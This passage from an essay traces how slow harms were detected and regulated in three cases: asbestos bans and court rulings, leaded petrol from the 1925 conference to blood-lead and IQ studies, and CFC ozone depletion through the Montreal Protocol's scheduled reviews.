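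The court also objected that EPA had counted lives saved over only 13 years and treated any saved later as an unmeasured benefit. A 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after that period ended. The judges were right that such a short period leaves out most of the benefit of a ban. But they may have misread the figures. A ban that began in 1990 could have prevented very few cancer deaths by 2000, so EPA's total probably included later deaths from exposures avoided during those 13 years. That would also explain why the agency discounted from the date of exposure.

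Either way, EPA had to measure benefits decades away, discount them heavily, and show that no milder rule would be enough, which together made slow harms hard to regulate. According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, the ruling left in place a ban on new uses and on a few products such as flooring felt and certain papers. Rothschild (2024) reports that EPA then stopped using this power to prohibit chemicals, and that people long regarded the law as having no practical effect.

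### The 2024 rule and its status

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and dropped the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA's first completed rule under the new version was a ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies were still known to import. EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024) sets out the deadlines:

- Imports for making chlorine had to stop at once. Eight plants still used asbestos filters, and the last has up to 12 years to replace them.
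- Replacement brakes and several smaller uses had six months.
- Most sheet gaskets had two years, and some had five. One nuclear site may use them until the end of 2037.

By then asbestos use had been declining for decades and most American consumer products no longer contained it, so the rule ended only the small amount of use that remained. It will prevent far fewer deaths than the 1989 ban could have.

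EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Chemical industry associations had sued to weaken the rule, while a steelworkers' union, firefighters and public health groups had sued to strengthen it. The cases went to the same appeals court that had rejected the first ban.

On 19 November 2026, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). None of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members, so the court did not consider whether the rule was lawful. The ban remains in force as written, but it has not passed the kind of judicial review that the 1989 ban failed. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride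 in September. The judges in the asbestos case noted that decision but declined to discuss its possible implications for other rules.

One firefighters' union in this case cited data showing that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma. Gelman, a lawyer who writes about workers' compensation, explains that the court rejected this as conjecture because the harm was not "certainly impending". Mesothelioma takes decades to develop, so people who can show that they are certain to fall ill were probably exposed too long ago for a new rule to help them.

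## Measurements in people and the environment: leaded petrol

The asbestos studies followed workers who had breathed a lot of dust. Leaded petrol instead exposed almost everyone to a little lead, and it caused no distinctive disease. Researchers eventually found the harm by measuring lead in ice, blood and children's teeth.

### The refinery deaths and the conference of 1925

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who later invented CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead prevents engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, and the first people harmed were the workers who made the concentrated additive.

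In late October 1924, five men died within a few days at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that another 35 of the 49 people who worked with the additive there developed tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Workers at a DuPont plant called their workplace "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. In May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated that between 11 and 15 people had died in all, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

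These deaths were weak evidence about the risk to the public, because the petrol on sale contained less than one part additive per thousand. General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. The contract eventually gave the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, a veto over publication. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public. New York City and several states banned leaded petrol anyway. Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the US Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington.

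Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who also consulted for Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings if the additive were dangerous, the same mistake Merrell's representative later made about thalidomide. Henderson had warned a month earlier, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that lead poisoning would develop so "insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

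The conference paid little attention to alternatives such as alcohol, which also prevents knock. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) includes a history of alcohol's use in fuel. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on a 30% alcohol blend. Alcohol was expensive, but it worked. By 1925, however, he and his employer were insisting that there was no alternative to tetraethyl lead.

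Henderson also pointed out that the Surgeon General had no legal power to permit or forbid the product, although federal officials would have had that power over a food. The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, who were to report by 1 January 1926 if possible.

### Two years of exposure and 252 men

The committee sent government doctors to Dayton and Cincinnati, in the part of Ohio where leaded petrol first came into general use. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the five groups of adult men they examined.

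| Group | Men | Lead in the samples | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | A little | None clear |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | About the same | None clear |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary petrol | 21 | Slightly more | None clear |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 | More again | None clear |
| Factory workers exposed to heavy lead dust | 61 | Far more | Definite symptoms |

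The design was good for its time. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and the other doctors and the laboratory staff did not know which fuel he used. They measured the lead in his faeces and counted speckled red blood cells, which lead can cause. The factory workers served as a check that these methods could detect lead.

In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The typical man had used or handled leaded petrol for about two years, and the committee said its negative result "holds good only for a period of this duration". It added that wider use might create very different conditions, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead eventually caused poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible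 people.

The study had severe limits. Only 134 of the men used or handled leaded petrol, and by the rule of three, finding no poisoning among 134 men is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 45. The sample contained no children, and every man in it was well enough to work.

The biggest weakness of the 1925 study was that it examined individual users, so it could not show what would happen in a city where almost every car emitted lead. The men in the leaded groups breathed exhaust from the cars they drove or serviced, but few other cars on the road burned leaded petrol, which never made up more than 5% of sales in either city. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, puts its later share of American petrol at 90%.

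David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, had told the conference that only "very careful and prolonged" study could justify calling leaded petrol safe. Eight months later he signed the committee's report. The committee explained that its deadline had ruled out a larger study, and it expected the work to continue. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund it.

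### Who did the follow-up research

The investigation lapsed and sales resumed. The committee's finding had a verification horizon of about two years and no expiry date, and no law required anyone to review it. This finding is the closest historical match to a short-term safety certificate with no enforced review.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), by a second committee, found that no state had adopted the regulations proposed in 1926, apparently because Ethyl had promised to follow them voluntarily. Even if adopted, they would have required regular medical checks only for workers who made or mixed the additive. The maximum concentration, about 3 cubic centimetres per gallon, was based on what companies were already selling, not on health research.

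Industry paid for the research that did take place. In 1928 Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who advised Ethyl, wrote that the public should not have to pay for such extensive studies, since the committee had found no immediate danger. The industry would pay for them, he wrote, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. His own study that year found no evidence of a hazard. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to start a laboratory, which he directed. Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years.

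In 1958 Ethyl asked to raise the maximum from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. American consumption of the additive had grown from 700,000 pounds a year in the early days to 510 million pounds in 1956. The second committee met for two days in January 1959. Ethyl and DuPont presented the medical and technical data, and Kehoe attended as Ethyl's consultant.

The committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926, and said it could have made a more objective decision if lead in people had been measured since then. It added that a conclusive answer was impossible without better medical data, and that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit. It still accepted the increase, because the available data did not show that the change would significantly add to the danger, but it asked the industry to proceed slowly and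 called for new studies without delay. Neglect of the first committee's advice had left a gap in the evidence, and that gap favoured the product.

### Kehoe's threshold and Patterson's measurements

Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, because even people who had never handled leaded petrol excreted it. He also argued that the body could get rid of small amounts, so lead did harm only above a threshold. He put that threshold at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dl), based on workers with obvious poisoning, and ordinary people's levels were well below it.

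This argument was plausible, since many substances are harmless in small doses and city streets had contained lead before leaded petrol. But Kehoe's evidence that ordinary lead levels were natural was weak. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with other men at the same plant, and critics objected that the second group had probably absorbed lead too. He eventually accepted this and went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the farmers' excreta but also in their food and utensils, which should have made him doubt that they were unexposed.

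Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution through his work measuring the age of the Earth from lead in rocks. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he developed extremely clean methods. He then used them to measure lead in tuna from the deep Pacific, ancient mummies and layers of Greenland ice, which preserve a dated record of lead in the air. This gave him a comparison with the time before heavy industry, which Kehoe had lacked.

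In 1965 Patterson published a paper that distinguished the "typical" levels of lead that most people had from the "natural" levels they would have had without pollution. Needleman and Gee report that Patterson and his colleagues found about 600 times as much lead in modern bodies as in pre-industrial ones. Kehoe's Mexican farmers and the drivers who used ordinary petrol in 1925 had typical levels, not natural ones. The drivers' samples contained lead from a source that the researchers could not identify.

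Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. In 1966 he and Patterson testified to a Senate subcommittee a week apart. Kehoe said that people had never been able to avoid absorbing lead. Patterson said that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year through the environment, while industry and transport emitted millions. Both statements could be true, but only Patterson's was relevant to whether existing lead levels were natural.

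Patterson lost research support because of his work. He refused research money from Ethyl that he thought was meant to buy favourable results. The Public Health Service then did not renew his contract, and the American Petroleum Institute ended his funding.

His measurements removed the main reason to think typical lead levels were safe, which was the belief that people had always lived with them, but did not show that those levels hurt anyone. If researchers had repeated the 1926 measurements every few years, they might have noticed much earlier that lead was rising, but anyone who believed in Kehoe's threshold would have dismissed the rise. Government scientists who surveyed three cities in the early 1960s found blood lead within the accepted range and saw no threat of poisoning.

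### The rule of 1973 and *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on people. The Oxford Lead Symposium reports that EPA wrote a separate rule on health grounds because it feared someone would invent a converter without platinum. American cars were then emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The rule, issued in December 1973, was to cut the average lead content of all petrol to half a gram per gallon in about five years.

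Ethyl, DuPont and other companies challenged the rule. They argued that lead in the air had poisoned nobody and that the effects reported at low doses did not amount to harm. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in 1976 by five votes to four.

The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to control a fuel additive that "will endanger" public health. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* the majority held that a significant risk of harm met this standard, so EPA could act before anyone had proved actual harm. EPA could also consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. This mattered because a child who already took in lead from paint and food might tolerate little more without harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

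EPA had reasonable but incomplete evidence that leaded petrol was harmful. It knew that many people had high blood lead and that children could swallow lead in dust, but the best-known study linking ordinary exposure to lower intelligence came out three years after the ruling. EPA had much stronger evidence for its 1989 asbestos ban but still lost in court, because the law on industrial chemicals required more than evidence of harm.

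### Lead in children's teeth

A blood test mainly shows recent exposure to lead, but milk teeth store lead for years. Herbert Needleman and colleagues (1979), in *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels*, collected shed teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They gave detailed tests to 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead and 100 whose teeth contained little. None of the children had a diagnosis of lead poisoning.

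The high-lead group had an average IQ about 4.5 points lower, after adjustment for factors such as the parents' IQ and education. Teachers, who did not know the tooth-test results, also rated the wider group of children. The more lead children had in their teeth, the more often teachers described them as distractible or disorganised.

Industry critics called the difference small, and for one child it is, since a person's score can vary by that much from one day to another. But Needleman and Gee point out that a five-point fall across a whole population would double the number of people with very low scores and halve the number with very high ones. This is about right if scores follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The fall then raises the share below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%.

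The serious scientific objection was that children who take in more lead also tend to be poorer, and no adjustment for family background is perfect. Children with learning difficulties might also put more dirt in their mouths, in which case lower intelligence would be a cause of higher lead intake. In 1983 an expert panel advising EPA concluded that the study neither supported nor refuted the link, but EPA accepted the results after a reanalysis.

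In 1991 two psychologists who had served as expert witnesses for companies in a lead pollution case accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A hearing at his university cleared him but found that he had inaccurately described how he selected the children. Needleman and Gee describe the industry's campaign as character assassination, though Needleman is not a neutral source. The case against lead no longer depends on his study.

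The best-known pooled analysis is *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, by Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005). It combined seven cohort studies that followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. Because the studies measured lead early, low intelligence is less likely to have come before the exposure.

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dl) | Estimated loss of IQ points |
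|---|---|
| From 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 |
| From 10 to 20 | 1.9 |
| From 20 to 30 | 1.1 |

The first few micrograms seem to do the most damage, and all of these levels are far below Kehoe's threshold. The greater harm at the lowest levels is the least certain part of the finding, because only 244 of the children had stayed below 10 µg/dl throughout. Poverty could still explain some of the association, but not why young monkeys given lead in experiments learned less well.

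Researchers can measure this harm by primary school, whereas mesothelioma takes decades to appear. A study would need about 175 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point difference in intelligence test scores. That is 350 children in all, about 100 more than the 252 men studied in 1925, and intelligence tests already existed. An early study might have missed the effect because exposure was still low. But by the 1940s the main obstacles were that nobody with money for research was testing apparently healthy children, and that few children with very little lead in their bodies remained for comparison.

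### Blood lead fell with lead in petrol

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that the two declines followed each other closely. In Philadelphia, lead in the air fell from about 1.3–1.6 micrograms per cubic metre in 1977 to 0.3–0.4 in 1980.

If nothing else had changed, those national figures would imply that petrol supplied about three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood in 1976 (37 ÷ 50). The true share may have been lower, because people were probably also getting less lead from other sources, such as the solder in food cans. Even so, the fall in blood lead was strong evidence against the industry's claim that airborne lead contributed very little.

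It also gave researchers large numbers of children with little lead in their blood, which they had lacked for decades. They could now compare children with 10 µg/dl to children with 1 or 2, and they found harm at levels that had recently been average. American health authorities have lowered the level they consider too high for a child from 60 µg/dl in the 1960s to 3.5 today. The national average in 1976 was about 15, roughly four times the level that now prompts concern in a child.

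### The end of leaded petrol and the lasting damage

Japan was the first country to regulate tetraethyl lead in petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. The United States cut the permitted amount steeply in 1985 and 1986 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that virtually every country was adding lead to motor fuel when its use peaked in the 1970s and 1980s.

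*Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* recounts that a partnership backed by the United Nations set out in 2002 to end the use of leaded petrol worldwide by the end of 2008. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, more than twelve years after that deadline and 96 years after the Washington conference. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

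McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had blood lead above 5 µg/dl as young children. They also estimated that the 2015 population had lost 824 million IQ points because of lead. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 points for those born between 1966 and 1970.

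These totals depend on several assumptions. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues estimated earlier children's blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol sold when those children were young. They converted blood lead into lost IQ using studies of children, and treated the loss as permanent. The totals are too high if poverty explains part of the association in those studies, or if the effect at low levels is less steep than it appears. They also include lead from paint, pipes and food, so petrol caused only part of the loss, though probably a large part for people born around 1970. The totals are therefore a rough guide to the damage, and the pattern across generations is more reliable than the exact number of IQ points.

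In a 2024 study, McFarland and colleagues used a similar method to estimate that lead had caused 151 million additional cases of mental disorder in the United States. This estimate is less certain because the evidence linking childhood lead exposure to later mental illness is more limited than the evidence on IQ.

Blood lead falls when exposure stops, but most of the lost IQ does not return. Lead also does not break down in the environment. Needleman and Gee report that lead levels in soils and sediments remain high, so children who play in the dust beside old city roads can still take in lead from petrol burned decades ago.

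## Prediction from theory: CFCs and the ozone layer

Scientists found the harm from lead by measuring it in people, but they predicted the harm from CFCs. In 1974 two chemists used laboratory data and a few air samples to conclude that the gases would destroy ozone, eleven years before anyone published evidence of the Antarctic hole. They were right about the danger, but nobody foresaw where the worst damage would appear or how soon.

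### Why CFCs passed the tests of 1930

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as coolants. All three are poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Thomas Midgley for a gas that would neither burn nor poison anyone. His team chose CFC-12, whose molecules have one carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms.

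Midgley and his colleagues put a guinea pig in a container of the gas, and it was unharmed. A second batch killed the animal because an impure ingredient had produced phosgene, a poison gas. Midgley later recalled that only one of their five bottles of that ingredient was pure. If they had opened a different bottle first, they might have abandoned CFCs. In 1930 he showed an audience of chemists that the gas was safe by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

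These tests gave the right answers, and CFCs were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. They were safe because their chemical bonds are so strong that almost nothing in a house or a lung can break them. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere can break them either, so CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, which contains most of the world's ozone.

The European Environment Agency acknowledges that scientists may have missed important clues before 1974. Chemists had known since the early twentieth century that chlorine and light break down ozone, and the first theory of how sunlight forms the ozone layer appeared in 1930. But it would be unfair to expect Midgley to have combined these facts, since CFC production was tiny and nobody could measure CFCs in outdoor air. He would have needed to ask where the gas went after it leaked, and no rule required him to.

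### Lovelock's measurements

In the late 1950s the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find a few parts of CFC in a trillion parts of air. Around 1970 he detected CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, in clean Atlantic air over western Ireland. He then sailed from Britain to Antarctica in 1971–72 and found the gas all along the route.

The atmosphere contained roughly as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made, so hardly any of it had broken down. Lovelock saw the gas mainly as a useful tracer of winds, and wrote in 1973 that its presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". He was right about poisoning, since the concentrations were minute. But his data were also the best available evidence that CFCs were accumulating.

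### The argument of 1974

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's results in 1972 and wondered what eventually became of the gas. Mario Molina joined him the next year and took up the problem. Their paper, published in *Nature* in June 1974, argued as follows:

1. Industry was making about 800,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year. Nearly all of it would escape, immediately from a spray can or years later from a scrapped refrigerator.
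2. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes these gases. They barely dissolve in rain, do not react with other common gases and do not absorb the sunlight that gets through the ozone layer.
3. They therefore drift upwards for years. Above about 25 km they meet shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom.
4. The chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃). The product, chlorine monoxide (ClO), then meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine:

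   Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

   ClO + O → Cl + O₂

5. The chlorine is now free to attack again. It stops only when it forms a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, which can eventually sink and wash out in rain. By then, one atom may have destroyed around 100,000 ozone molecules.

The last step explains how less than a million tonnes of CFCs a year could threaten about three billion tonnes of ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the chlorine cycle while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle. Many of the reaction rates were also available, because governments had paid for research on whether supersonic aircraft would damage ozone. Molina and Rowland's main contribution was to identify a very large source of chlorine that nobody had considered.

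They estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Current estimates of the average lifetime are about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12. If *B* is the amount in the air, *E* the yearly emissions and *τ* the lifetime, then:

yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/*τ*

The amount stops rising only when *B* = *Eτ*. With emissions of 300,000 tonnes a year, CFC-11 would level off at 15.6 million tonnes, roughly ten times the amount in the air in the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland likewise predicted that concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time, even if production never grew.

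If emissions stop, the share of a gas left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is its atmospheric lifetime. After fifty years, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be in the atmosphere. If regulators waited for visible damage before acting, decades of further harm would therefore already be unavoidable.

Manufacturers objected that volcanoes and sea salt release far more chlorine than CFCs do, but rain removes most of that chlorine before it reaches the stratosphere. By 1976 scientists had used balloons to show that CFCs became scarcer with height, and had also detected chlorine monoxide. The theory predicted both results, though nobody had yet seen ozone decline because of CFCs.

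### How the forecasts rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences published a series of reports forecasting how much ozone the world would eventually lose. Each forecast assumed that emissions would continue at roughly their current rate until concentrations levelled off, which would take about a century.

| Report | Predicted eventual loss, averaged over the globe |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
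| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Most of these changes came from new laboratory measurements. In 1977, for example, chemists found that one reaction involving nitric oxide was dozens of times faster than they had thought. This reaction led to more free chlorine in the models, so the predicted ozone loss jumped. Better measurements of other reactions later brought it down again.

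The lower forecasts weakened the case for regulation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely.

Updating on better measurements was reasonable, but a forecast that had fallen from 16% to 2–4% in five years deserved less trust than its narrow range implied. The range reflected uncertainty about the reactions in the models and could not account for reactions the modellers had left out.

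### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much larger ozone loss than anyone had predicted. The Survey had measured ozone above its Halley Bay station since 1957, using an instrument that compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one of which ozone absorbs more strongly. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to below 200, mostly since the mid-1970s. One hundred Dobson units represent a layer of pure ozone 1 millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026), so the layer above Halley Bay had shrunk from about 3 millimetres to less than 2.

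Farman at first suspected a faulty instrument, but a replacement gave the same result. A British station further north recorded a smaller decline.

The forecast of 2–4% was for the whole world, so it is not directly comparable with the loss of one-third over Antarctica in October. The actual loss, averaged over the globe and the year, peaked at around 5% in the early 1990s. The models were still badly wrong, because they did not predict a hole and they placed most of the ozone loss at about 40 km, whereas the ozone in the hole disappeared mainly between 12 and 20 km.

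### What the models had left out

The models covered reactions between gases, which leave most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles release chlorine from these compounds.

Thin clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter, when the temperature drops below about −78°C. On their particles the two compounds react:

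HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms that attack ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, so the air has less reactive nitrogen to bind the chlorine again. The cycle proposed in 1974 would still be slow here, because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in weak sunlight. But Luisa and Mario Molina showed that two ClO molecules can join and then break apart in sunlight, which frees the chlorine without any oxygen atoms.

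NOAA describes how the polar vortex, a ring of wind around Antarctica, holds in the cold air that these clouds need. The hole closes when the vortex breaks up and ozone-rich air flows in.

Scientists had proposed two serious rival explanations. Some thought rising air had replaced the ozone-rich air, and others thought solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. NASA tested these ideas in August and September 1987 by flying a converted spy plane from Chile into the hole. On 16 September its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide exactly where ozone fell. Levels of the nitrogen compounds were low, which ruled out the solar theory.

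Scientists had known that such clouds existed, but hardly anyone had thought their chemistry mattered. The models left it out, and better measurements of the reactions they did include could not have corrected the omission. Any safety finding that relies on a model of the world faces the same problem, including those based on the world models in guaranteed safe AI.

### What happened to the satellite data

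NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had measured ozone since 1978. Its software marked values below 180 Dobson units as probable errors but kept them, contrary to a popular story that NASA's computers deleted the evidence of the hole.

NASA scientists noticed a cluster of these marked values over Antarctica in 1984. They checked the values against readings from the South Pole ground station, which wrongly showed about 300 units, so they doubted the satellite. They had submitted a conference summary before Farman's paper appeared, but had not published a full result. In 1986 they confirmed that the hole covered the whole continent.

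In 1984, a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also presented unusually low ozone readings from another Antarctic station. His record of the low values covered about a year, so it could not show a trend. The British team had an old-fashioned instrument and 27 years of measurements from the same place, which made it much harder to dismiss their result as an error.

### Action before proof: the aerosol bans

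Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. Federal agencies proposed a national ban in 1977 and issued the final rules in March 1978, so sources give different dates for it. The ban covered nearly all aerosols, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community limited production capacity and required a 30% cut in aerosol use.

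The aerosol bans cost little because manufacturers could replace CFCs with butane or propane, which were cheaper, or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. Many customers had already stopped buying sprays. Governments mostly did not restrict CFCs in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, because replacements were harder to find. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was close to its earlier peak.

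### The Montreal Protocol and its reviews

In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987, the day of the decisive flight through the hole. It required developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century.

The European Environment Agency notes that the treaty uses the term "precautionary measures". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately did not consider the ozone hole because its cause was still disputed. News of the hole probably still made agreement easier, but the formal case relied on the theory and on forecasts of gradual ozone loss.

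A 50% cut in emissions was far too small to stop CFC-12 from building up in the air. In 1986 the air contained about 8.5 million tonnes of it, and natural processes removed about 1/102 of that, or 83,000 tonnes, a year. Emissions were more than 400,000 tonnes a year, so even to stop the rise, they had to fall by around 80%. If they had fallen only to 200,000 tonnes, the amount in the air would have kept rising, eventually to about 20 million tonnes.

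The treaty worked because governments kept tightening it. It requires them to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels. They can then vote by a two-thirds majority, subject to safeguards for both developed and developing countries, to speed up the cuts for any substance already listed. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification.

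| Year | Main decision |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Developed countries to halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| 1990 | Developed countries to end CFC use by 2000, and poorer countries by 2010; a fund to help poorer countries |
| 1992 | Developed countries to end CFC use by 1996 |
| 2007 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs |
| 2016 | Cuts in HFCs, the replacements for HCFCs |

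Scheduled reviews and much stronger evidence both contributed to this. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced within weeks that it would stop making CFCs. But the reviews gave governments a fixed occasion to act on such findings, and no similar reviews followed the 1926 report on leaded petrol.

The reviews have also dealt with harm from the replacements. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes them as very powerful greenhouse gases. It cites an estimate that the 2016 Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the UN office that administers the treaty. The response was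 slow, since scientists already knew in the early 1990s that HFCs trap heat.

### Unexpected emissions of CFC-11

Countries reported almost no production of CFC-11 after 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found that the amount in the air was falling about half as fast as it had been before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas illegally.

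Undercover investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

The detection delay was about six years, which is short compared with asbestos or lead. Researchers measured the air directly, so they did not have to rely on anyone's honesty. But nobody has found where the rest of the increase came from, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

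That gap remains. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments discussed new stations at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on the arrangements. They also considered HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries report. WMO has warned that its ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

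Some emissions are legal because the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. The International Ozone Commission notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions from these uses than expected.

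### When the ozone layer will recover

The 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would recover last over the Antarctic, around 2066. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that the executive summary of the 2026 edition has been released ahead of the full report. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected recovery later this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from chemical ingredients, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

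A single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO reports that the greatest ozone deficit in 2025 was 36.7 million tonnes, more than 25% below the average for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept more air cold. NOAA quotes an estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000. The hole was also shallower than the worst ones. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) gives the year's lowest reading at the South Pole as 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006.

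Some harm to people will continue after the emissions stop. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years among people who were then children.

### Was this a success of precaution?

The regulation of CFCs was only partly precautionary. The aerosol bans came before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol came before scientists had settled the cause of that damage. But 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air more than doubled in that time. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs only in 1990, when the evidence was already conclusive.

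The first limits were still valuable because negotiating a treaty from nothing after 1987 would have taken longer, and every year of delay would have added gases that last for decades. In a 2009 simulation led by NASA's Paul Newman, letting these emissions grow by 3% a year destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

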